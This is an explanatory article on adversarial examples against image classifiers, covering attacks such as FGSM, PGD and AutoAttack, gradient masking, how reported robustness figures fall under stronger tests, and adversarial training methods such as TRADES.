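# How far defences against adversarial examples fall short of ideal robustness

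## Adversarial examples and what an ideal defence would do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts that people can barely see, and the network gives the altered copy a different label, often with high confidence. The problem extends beyond the laboratory. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, lists cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

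Spammers were slipping past simple filters by adding innocent words to their messages as early as 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found adversarial examples for deep networks, and gave them that name, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change to the image that would make the network output that label. They altered a random selection of photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had classified correctly, and it then labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

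Two of their observations ruled out simple explanations. First, random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while much smaller adversarial changes reduced accuracy to 0%. Second, adversarial examples carry over between models. Between 2% and 87% of the examples made to fool one digit classifier also fooled another, depending on the pair of networks, so the vulnerability is not an accident of a single training run.

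### The threat model

Calling a model robust means little without specifying what it is robust to. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) asks researchers to give a threat model for every defence, stating the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may want the model to output any wrong label or a particular one. The usual assumption is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model, its weights and how the defence works. This follows an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public.

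Capability is the part that needs numbers. The perturbation set contains all the altered versions of an input that the threat model allows, and ε (epsilon) is the limit on the size of the change. Most of the research uses the simplest such set, in which every colour value may move by at most ε, independently of the others:

$$\mathcal{S} = \{\delta : |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}$$

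Here δ is the list of changes, one for each colour value. Mathematicians call a limit on the size of the largest change a limit in the ℓ∞ norm.

The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, and the usual perturbation limit there is 8/255. A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 8, about 3% of the full range. A pixel with red 200, green 120 and blue 4 can become anything from 192 to 208 in red, 112 to 128 in green and 0 to 12 in blue (values below 0 do not exist). A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 colour values. With 17 options for most of them, the perturbation set holds on the order of 10^3,780 images, too many to check one by one.

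The limit ε is supposed to be small enough that the true label stays the same. If ε is too large, the task makes no sense. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey. Even a sensible ε gives an artificial problem, since real attackers can rotate an image, put a sticker on a sign or do anything else that works. Carlini and his co-authors defend the artificial problem by arguing that a model which fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with fewer restrictions. The problem is also exactly defined. *Position* (2025), a position paper on attacks against language models, argues that progress has been slow even on this "toy" problem, and that the newer problems are harder to define,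 solve and evaluate.

### Two attacks

Training a classifier means lowering its loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The attacker wants the reverse. For a model with weights θ, an input x and a correct label y, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

that is, to find the allowed change that raises the loss L the most. Solving this exactly is usually out of reach, and practical attacks settle for a good approximation. They rely on the gradient, which gives, for each colour value, how quickly the loss would rise if that value went up a little. Anyone who has the weights can compute it cheaply.

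Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
2. Add ε to every colour value whose gradient is positive, and subtract ε from every one whose gradient is negative.
3. Clip the result to the valid range of colours.

In symbols, $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$. In their demonstration on the image classifier GoogLeNet, an ε equal to the smallest step of an 8-bit image changed the predicted label.

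The weakness of FGSM is that it trusts the gradient at the starting point for the whole distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack, takes smaller steps and looks again after each one:

1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient there, and move every colour value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
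3. Bring any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, and if there is time, start again from other random points.

One round of PGD is $\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\big)$. PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With ε = 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

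### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows why a change of 3% per colour value can do so much. Suppose it separates cats from dogs by a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values of a photograph, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

A positive score s means "cat", and the logistic function turns the score into a probability. Suppose the weights, some positive and some negative, have an average size of 0.05. Suppose also that a cat photograph has s = 2, which the classifier converts to an 88% probability of being a cat.

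The gradient of the loss now points in the opposite direction to the weights, so FGSM lowers every colour value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every one that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0314 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0016, but together the 3,072 changes lower it by about 4.8, to −2.8. The probability of "cat" drops to 6%.

Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the changes cancel, and (with weights of equal size) the score typically shifts by about 0.09. The number of inputs matters just as much. With ten inputs instead of 3,072, even the best-aimed change would move the score by only 0.016. In general, the best-aimed change shifts the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs, so the shift grows with n even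 though no single value moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a real linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25, which is a large change but leaves the digits legible.

They went on to argue that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly near a given input. This claim is less secure, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports tests on trained networks in which the output bent more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one, the opposite of what the linear account assumes. The arithmetic above is therefore exact for linear models but at best a partial explanation for deep networks.

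### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the space between two bounds

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model gives the correct label on every member of the perturbation set. An input counts as an error if the model mislabels even one of the 10^3,780 images in its set.

This makes robust accuracy hard to measure. A successful attack produces an image that the model gets wrong, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The lower bound is certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which there is a mathematical proof that no allowed change alters the model's correct answer.

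The gap can be closed for small networks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) expressed a network as linear constraints, with an on/off variable for each unit whose state could change, and gave the result to an optimisation solver. For every test image, the solver either produced an adversarial example or proved that none existed. The table converts their reported errors to accuracies for four small digit classifiers of the same design, each trained for a different ε.

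| ε (on a scale from 0 to 1) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD (upper bound) | Exact robust accuracy | Best earlier proof (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

At ε = 0.1, PGD's estimate of robustness is nearly right. At ε = 0.4, it overstates robustness by almost ten points, and the earlier proof understates it by more than thirteen. Exact answers are harder to get for other networks. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so in practice the computation required can increase very rapidly as networks grow. Small networks can also be hard to verify. For a digit classifier with just 500 units, trained by another method, Tjeng and colleagues hit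 their time limit so often that they could only place its robust accuracy between 69% and 86%.

For large image classifiers, nearly every published robustness figure is an upper bound on the true robustness, and how close it comes depends on the attack used to measure it. The usual test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, which the public ranking *RobustBench* (2020) applies to all its models. A defence with unusual parts also needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed specifically against that defence.

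### The ideal defence

An ideal defence is a classifier that answers correctly on every allowed alteration that leaves the true label unchanged, without losing accuracy on unaltered inputs. The last condition rules out trivial solutions. Perturbations cannot fool a program that answers "cat" to everything or one that refuses every image it has not seen before, but both are useless. In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) exclude the second case by requiring their idealised model to accept and correctly classify all valid inputs, though it may reject nonsense.

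Existing models meet neither part of the definition. The most robust CIFAR-10 model surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images. Out of 10,000 test images, the robust model gets 640 wrong without an attack, and AutoAttack makes it fail on about 1,830 more.

The size of that shortfall depends on the standard used to measure it. The obvious standard is a perfect score. Mądry and colleagues define this in terms of loss. If the worst loss in the perturbation set, averaged over the data, is close to zero, no allowed attack can succeed. But an ideal defence in the sense above could score below 100%, because robust accuracy compares answers with the original label even where the alteration has made a horse look like something else. An ideal defence need not still label that image "horse".

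That is a reason to compare models with people who judge the same attacked images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used a small study to estimate human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 images at around 90%. The best model is about 15 points below that figure and about 25 points below a perfect score.

A third standard is the best classifier that the data permit. If two images with different labels differ by no more than 16/255 in any colour value, the image halfway between them belongs to both perturbation sets, and no classifier can give it both labels. If such pairs are common, neither people nor machines can achieve perfect robust accuracy, and the best attainable score is determined by how much the classes overlap.

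Defences that aim for any of these levels fall into a few families. Adversarial training trains the model on adversarial examples made against it. Bayesian methods average over many plausible sets of weights, in the hope that the resulting networks will disagree on adversarial inputs and so make them detectable. Detectors try to recognise such inputs and reject them. Purification alters each input before classification to remove the adversarial change, and ensembles combine several models so that an attacker has to fool them together. Certified defences come with a proof that no change within the limit can alter the answer. According to *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024), only the robustness from adversarial training has withstood years of attacks at the usual values of ε, while the certified guarantees hold for much smaller changes.

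## How robustness is measured and why reported figures fall

Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, so later tests of the same model can lower the figure but not raise it. Published figures usually fall because someone has found a better attack on the same model.

The falls are often large. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested 49 defended models from recent papers and found lower robustness than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One digit classifier fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had restarted PGD 180 times.

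### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein ran these tests with AutoAttack, which they built to correct two common failures of PGD. One is the fixed step size, which tends to make the loss plateau after a few iterations, however many more the evaluator runs. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the perturbation set, and checks its progress at preset intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and continues from the best point so far.

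The other failure comes from the loss itself. A classifier computes a score z (a "logit") for each class and converts the scores to probabilities p. The usual cross-entropy loss is −log p for the correct class y, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the model is almost certain of the correct class, p for that class is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and the whole gradient nearly disappears. Suppose the scores are 10 for the correct class and 4 and 1 for two others, which gives the correct class a probability of 99.7%. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no decision on any image, but it reduces the wrong classes' probabilities to below 10^−260, which ordinary 32-bit precision rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

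Croce and Hein therefore added a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it equals −6/9 both before and after the multiplication. The choice of loss can matter a great deal. For one CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy, Auto-PGD left 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss and 41.16% with a version of the DLR loss.

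AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, each on the images that have survived so far:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label instead of the highest loss within ε. It uses gradients of the scores, and it works on some models where the gradient of the loss is useless.
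4. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that bring the scores closer to a mistake. It uses no gradients at all and may query the model 5,000 times per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters because different attacks succeed on different images. If one attack fails on images 1 to 6 out of ten and another fails on images 5 to 10, each alone suggests 60% robust accuracy, but only images 5 and 6 resist both. Each attack also does badly on some models. In the worst case, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy 89 points higher than the best single attack did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and under 12 for the DLR version of Auto-PGD.

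Mądry's adversarially trained network keeps 45.8% accuracy under PGD with 20 steps and 44.04% under AutoAttack. The small difference is a good sign for the network. But AutoAttack always uses the same settings, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, cites a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

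### Gradient masking

A vanishing cross-entropy gradient is one case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer lead to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguished three forms of gradient masking that result from a defence's design and developed attacks for each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step of the computation has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, while raising it to 0.71 changes one digit. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

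The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Software computes a gradient in two passes, a forward pass that produces the output and a backward pass that multiplies derivatives from the last layer back to the input. BPDA keeps the real defence in the forward pass and puts a smooth stand-in for the troublesome step in the backward pass. For thermometer encoding, the stand-in was a ramp that rises gradually with the colour value. If a defence cleans up an image with a function g that changes it only slightly, the attacker can simply pretend in the backward pass that g does nothing:

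$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x = g(x)}$$

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) uses approximate gradients, so each attack step is slightly off, but the errors matter little over many steps. Thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) under its designers' own attack, but 0% under BPDA. When combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% under the designers' attack and 30% under BPDA. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding made the model weaker. The model had trained only against a weak attack, so it did not learn to resist a strong one.

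Random gradients arise when a defence makes random choices each time it runs, for example by switching off some of the network's units. A gradient computed for one set of choices may be wrong for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) attacks the average over the randomness instead. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker runs the defence n times at each step and follows

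$$\bar{g} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n}{n}$$

where g₁ to gₙ are the gradients from the separate runs. Ten runs were enough to bring a defence that switches off random units down to 0% at ε = 0.031. The designers of another defence, which randomly resizes and pads the image, had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. EOT reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

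Vanishing or exploding gradients occur in defences that run a long loop for every input. The backward pass multiplies one derivative per iteration, so a hundred derivatives of 0.8 give a product of about 2 × 10^−10. Attackers can use BPDA here too, or search only among inputs that the loop would leave unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, but not proved, to have white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The reported figures held up for the other two, both forms of adversarial training.

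### Adaptive tests that were not adaptive enough

The share of new defences whose designers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, chosen for their variety, and found attacks that reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the claimed figure.

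The attacks that broke these defences required no new techniques. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack built for an earlier one, without adapting it. Others had maximised a loss that can be high even when the model answers correctly, so even a perfect optimiser would have failed. One defence passed its outputs through log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but produces unstable gradients when computed, and removing that step broke the defence. Another defence was random enough to mislabel unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could defeat it by submitting the same image until it made a mistake.

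Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single attack strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This makes it hard to compare many defences on equal terms.

### What the leaderboard shows

RobustBench, the public ranking, deals with the problem by restricting which models it accepts. Its organisers run AutoAttack on each model themselves. As they explain in *RobustBench*, they exclude models with zero gradients, models that make random choices and models that run an optimisation loop for each input, because no standard test works reliably on these. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and list the lowest figure anyone has obtained for each model in a separate column. Bunzel still describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field.

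Comparing the two columns shows how well AutoAttack does on the models admitted to the list. The RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 98 defended models, and for 16 of them somebody has recorded a figure below AutoAttack's. Eleven of these 16 are ordinary adversarially trained networks, whose figures fell by at most 0.13 points. The four models that lost more than half a point all contain an unusual component. AutoAttack therefore seems close to the best known attacks on plain networks, though probably nobody has tried anything else on many of the listed models.

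The table shows the four models. The "base model" is the same network without the added component.

| Component | Base model | With component, AutoAttack | With component, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | not listed | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

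k-Winners-Take-All masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the outputs 0.90, 0.80 and 0.79 become 0.90, 0.80 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the last output to 0.81, the layer instead produces 0.90, 0 and 0.81. Such jumps occur throughout the network, and the gradient at any point describes only the small plateau around it.

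The designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy for the model on the leaderboard, but Croce and Hein's attacks showed that it was much lower. FAB fooled the model on none of the images it had classified correctly, while the two versions of Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%. Square Attack, which uses no information about the model's internals, reduced it to 20.44%. Thirty restarts of Square Attack, together with one run of Auto-PGD, reduced it to 7.40%.

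Tramèr and colleagues attacked another model of this type, an adversarially trained network whose designers claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack. At each step they averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around the image, which largely cancelled out the jumps and revealed the overall slope. Accuracy fell to 0.16%. The designers had relied partly on transfer attacks, which build adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the network and try them on the defended one. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% or less.

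The neural-ODE defence takes the features computed by an adversarially trained network and lets them evolve according to a differential equation. Its designers chose the equation so that nearby starting points settle into the same state, which should cancel small changes to the image. They tested it with transfer attacks from the base network, but *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) found a mistake in the test. When AutoAttack fails to find an adversarial example, it returns the original image. Because the base network was robust, most of the "attacked" images passed to the defence were unaltered.

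Croce and colleagues instead altered each image to raise the base network's loss as far as possible, then used the altered images to attack the full defence. The version they tested had a reported accuracy under attack of 57.76%. Their attack lowered this to 52.2%, below the 53.9% of the base network alone. The same approach produced the 64.20% figure on the leaderboard. They studied nine defences that do extra computation for each input, most of them purification methods, and found that the designers had overestimated the robustness of all nine.

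*MeanSparse* (2024) describes a smaller modification, made after training. It replaces a feature value with its channel's mean over the training images whenever the two differ by less than a set multiple of the channel's standard deviation. This is meant to block the small variations that an attacker exploits. Within that range, however, the output is constant and the gradient is zero, so AutoAttack gets no signal there. When Auto-PGD with BPDA restored the signal, an apparent gain of one to one and a half points turned into a small loss on both networks in the table.

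Bunzel gives 75.28% as the score of the most robust CIFAR-10 model. This is MeanSparse's score under AutoAttack, and it has since been lowered. The highest score that nobody has yet lowered is 73.71%, for the network MeanSparse is built on. That is about 26 points short of a perfect score.

### How to judge a robustness claim

Most of these failures leave traces in the results. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues and the list of warning signs from Athalye and colleagues suggest the following checks:

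1. Read the threat model, and see whether the designers have released the code and the trained model. Without these, outsiders can hardly test the claim.
2. Identify what the defence adds to an existing network, and compare it with that network under the strongest attack on each. A gain that only appears under a standard attack is suspect.
3. Look at accuracy as ε grows. It should fall steadily to the level of guessing. If accuracy is still high at ε = 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture grey, the attack is failing.
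4. Compare the attacks with each other. PGD should beat a one-step attack, and white-box attacks should beat black-box ones, image by image as well as on average. Sampling 100,000 random points should not turn up adversarial examples that PGD missed.
5. Check that the attack has run long enough. Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, white-box attacks usually need 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need over 100,000 queries.
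6. Look for an attack on the unusual part of the defence, with BPDA for steps that have no useful derivative and EOT for randomness. As a control, fix the random choices. If the attack fails even then, the attack itself is faulty.
7. Make sure that an image counts as robust only if it survives every attack.

k-Winners-Take-All fails the fourth check, and the second exposes both the neural ODE and MeanSparse. A defence that passes all seven may still be weak. Carlini and colleagues say that their own list is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some ineffective defences probably satisfy all of it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to a habit that grew up around the five warning signs from 2018. Researchers had begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof that gradients were not masked, but the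 signs do not cover every case, especially among defences that add random noise.

### AI agents as attackers

Careful re-testing takes experts a lot of time, and few papers attempt it. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Much of the effort goes into getting other people's code to run. In the study of ICLR 2018 defences, re-implementing them took five times as long as attacking them.

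In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could take over the work of breaking defences. They started from almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences against adversarial images with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of effort, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a self-study course, also based on published methods but rewritten to be short and clear.

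An agent receives a defence's code, a working version of the model, a value of ε and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. It breaks the defence if the model's accuracy on those images falls below half its clean accuracy. The agents worked in four stages: run the model, make it differentiable, try FGSM, and extend it to PGD. In the March 2025 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences.

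Agents mostly failed at the early stages. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable, attacked 13 successfully with FGSM and broke 11 with PGD. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. The agents also failed to find the fix when gradients were masked.

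The version published at the ICML conference later that year, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and a combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. These models are well over a year old, and coding agents have improved greatly since, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do. A score of 100% may not be attainable, because Mądry's network keeps slightly more than half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, and an agent that attacked it as well as anyone has would probably still not be credited with breaking it.

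Even the 2025 results qualify Tramèr's view that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. An agent that reads a defence's code and writes an attack for it is adapting to that defence, which a fixed set of attacks cannot do. If agents become reliable at this, a leaderboard could require an adaptive test for every entry and drop its restrictions on which defences it accepts.

### Measuring robustness without attacks

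Some methods estimate robustness without running attacks. They use other properties of a model, such as how far an input lies from the point where the label changes, or how well the network separates the classes internally. Talluri describes a measure of class separation that is about 30 times faster than PGD, but its inventors tested it only on convolutional networks, an older design for image classifiers.

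In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose measuring robustness by the shape of a model's gradients. They hypothesise that a robust model is most sensitive along the visible structures in an image, while a weaker model has scattered sensitivities. Their method, Structural Gradient Alignment, computes one gradient for each image, reduces both the gradient and the image to edge maps, and measures how well the two maps overlap. The model's score is the average over a few images, which need no labels and can come from any public collection.

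A test on 38 models compared the method's rankings with PGD's. Using ten images, the method put 83.72% of model pairs in the same order as PGD, compared with 50% for guessing. For large models that answer questions about images, the figure was 73%. The method scored 14 classifiers in 18 seconds, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours to score one.

That speed makes the method useful for sorting a large collection before testing the best candidates properly, but it cannot replace the tests. At 84% agreement, about 15 of the 91 pairs in a list of 14 models would be in the wrong order. The score is neither an accuracy nor a bound on one, and Wang and colleagues say a general theory connecting it to robustness is still missing. It depends on gradients, so a defence that masks them would distort the score too, though not necessarily in the defence's favour. Because the evidence for the method is its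 agreement with attacks, it cannot yet show where the attacks are wrong.

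## Adversarial training

Both of the ICLR 2018 defences whose figures held up under attacks by Athalye and colleagues used adversarial training, which means attacking the network throughout training and correcting its answers on the attacked images. Nearly every model near the top of the public leaderboards was trained this way or contains a model that was.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the worst loss anywhere in that image's perturbation set:

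$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the problem the attacker tries to solve, and 𝔼 is the average over images x and their labels y. Mądry and colleagues made this form standard.

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact answer. The best attack on a cat photograph lowers its score s by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training has to make the ordinary loss small for the reduced score

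$$s - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

In the earlier example of a classifier for cats and dogs, the attack took the score from 2 to −2.8, which raises the loss from 0.13 to 2.86. Training on such attacked images changes which weights are useful. Suppose a certain colour value is on average m above some midpoint in cats and m below it in dogs. A positive weight w on that value adds wm to the score of a typical cat but lets the attacker subtract wε. In ordinary training the weight can be useful however small m is. In adversarial training it helps only if m is larger than ε. Thousands of faint cues that help on unaltered images therefore do more harm than good under attack, which is one reason why robust models lose clean accuracy.

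### One training step

Deep networks have no such formula, so training relies on PGD to find a bad enough alteration. With the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, one step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 training images with their labels.
2. Attack every image with PGD, using the network's current weights, a random starting point, ten steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255.
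3. Run the attacked images through the network and compute the loss against the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, treating the attacked images as fixed, and move the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Discard the attacked images and draw the next batch.

Training has to rerun the attack after each weight update because adversarial examples made for the old weights become less effective. It can treat the attacked images as fixed when computing the gradient if the attack has found the true maximum of the loss. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the attacked image is then also a gradient of the worst-case loss. If the attack is weak, the gradient comes from an image with a lower loss than the worst case, and training can go wrong.

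According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training step of this kind requires about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A rough count gives the same ratio. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, a backward pass takes about two, one for the gradients that travel down through the layers to the image and one for the gradients of the weights, so an ordinary step takes three. An attack step needs no weight gradients and takes two units, so the attack's ten steps take 20. Their loss (TRADES, explained below) also uses the unaltered images, which adds one forward pass before the attack and increases the final update from three units to six. The total is 27 units, nine times the three units of an ordinary step. Training their best model took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations, even though the pictures were only 32 × 32 pixels.

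"Free" adversarial training avoids most of this extra computation. It computes the gradients for both the image and the weights in one backward pass, so it can update the perturbation and the weights together. It repeats each batch several times and carries the perturbation over between repetitions. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) trained 36 image classifiers this way, with four repetitions per batch. Free training gives up some robustness in exchange for the faster training. Its entry on RobustBench has 41.47% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% for Mądry's network of the same design.

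### TRADES

Robust error has two sources. The model may mislabel the original image, or it may label the original correctly and change its answer under attack. The best plain network on the leaderboard fails on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 632 of them without any attack and 1,997 because an attack flips the answer. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each source its own term:

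$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

L is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, and p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two such lists differ:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

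The KL term measures how much the model's output changes between the original and perturbed images, without using the correct label. It is zero when the two outputs are equal. The attack needs a random start because the divergence is at its minimum at the original image, so its gradient there is zero.

The factor β sets the weight given to stability relative to accuracy. For example, one network might give a cat photograph a 90% probability of "cat", which an attack can lower to 60%, while a less confident network goes from 70% to 65%. The first network has a clean loss of 0.11 and a divergence of 0.23, and the second has a clean loss of 0.36 and a divergence of 0.006. With β = 1, the totals are 0.33 and 0.36, so training favours the first network. With β = 5, they are 1.24 and 0.38, so training favours the second.

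On RobustBench, TRADES reaches 53.08% robust accuracy, nine points more than Mądry's network of the same design, but its clean accuracy is two points lower (84.92% against 87.14%). A larger β does not always increase robustness. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) varied β for a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. Raising β from 3 to 6 reduced both clean accuracy, from 94.35% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy, from 71.31% to 70.69%. For WideResNets, the convolutional networks that fill most of the leaderboard, earlier work had found β = 5 to be best.

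### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on FGSM examples saves computation by using one attack step instead of ten. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, it correctly classified 90.3% of unaltered images, 95.1% of those altered by FGSM and 0.0% of those altered by PGD.

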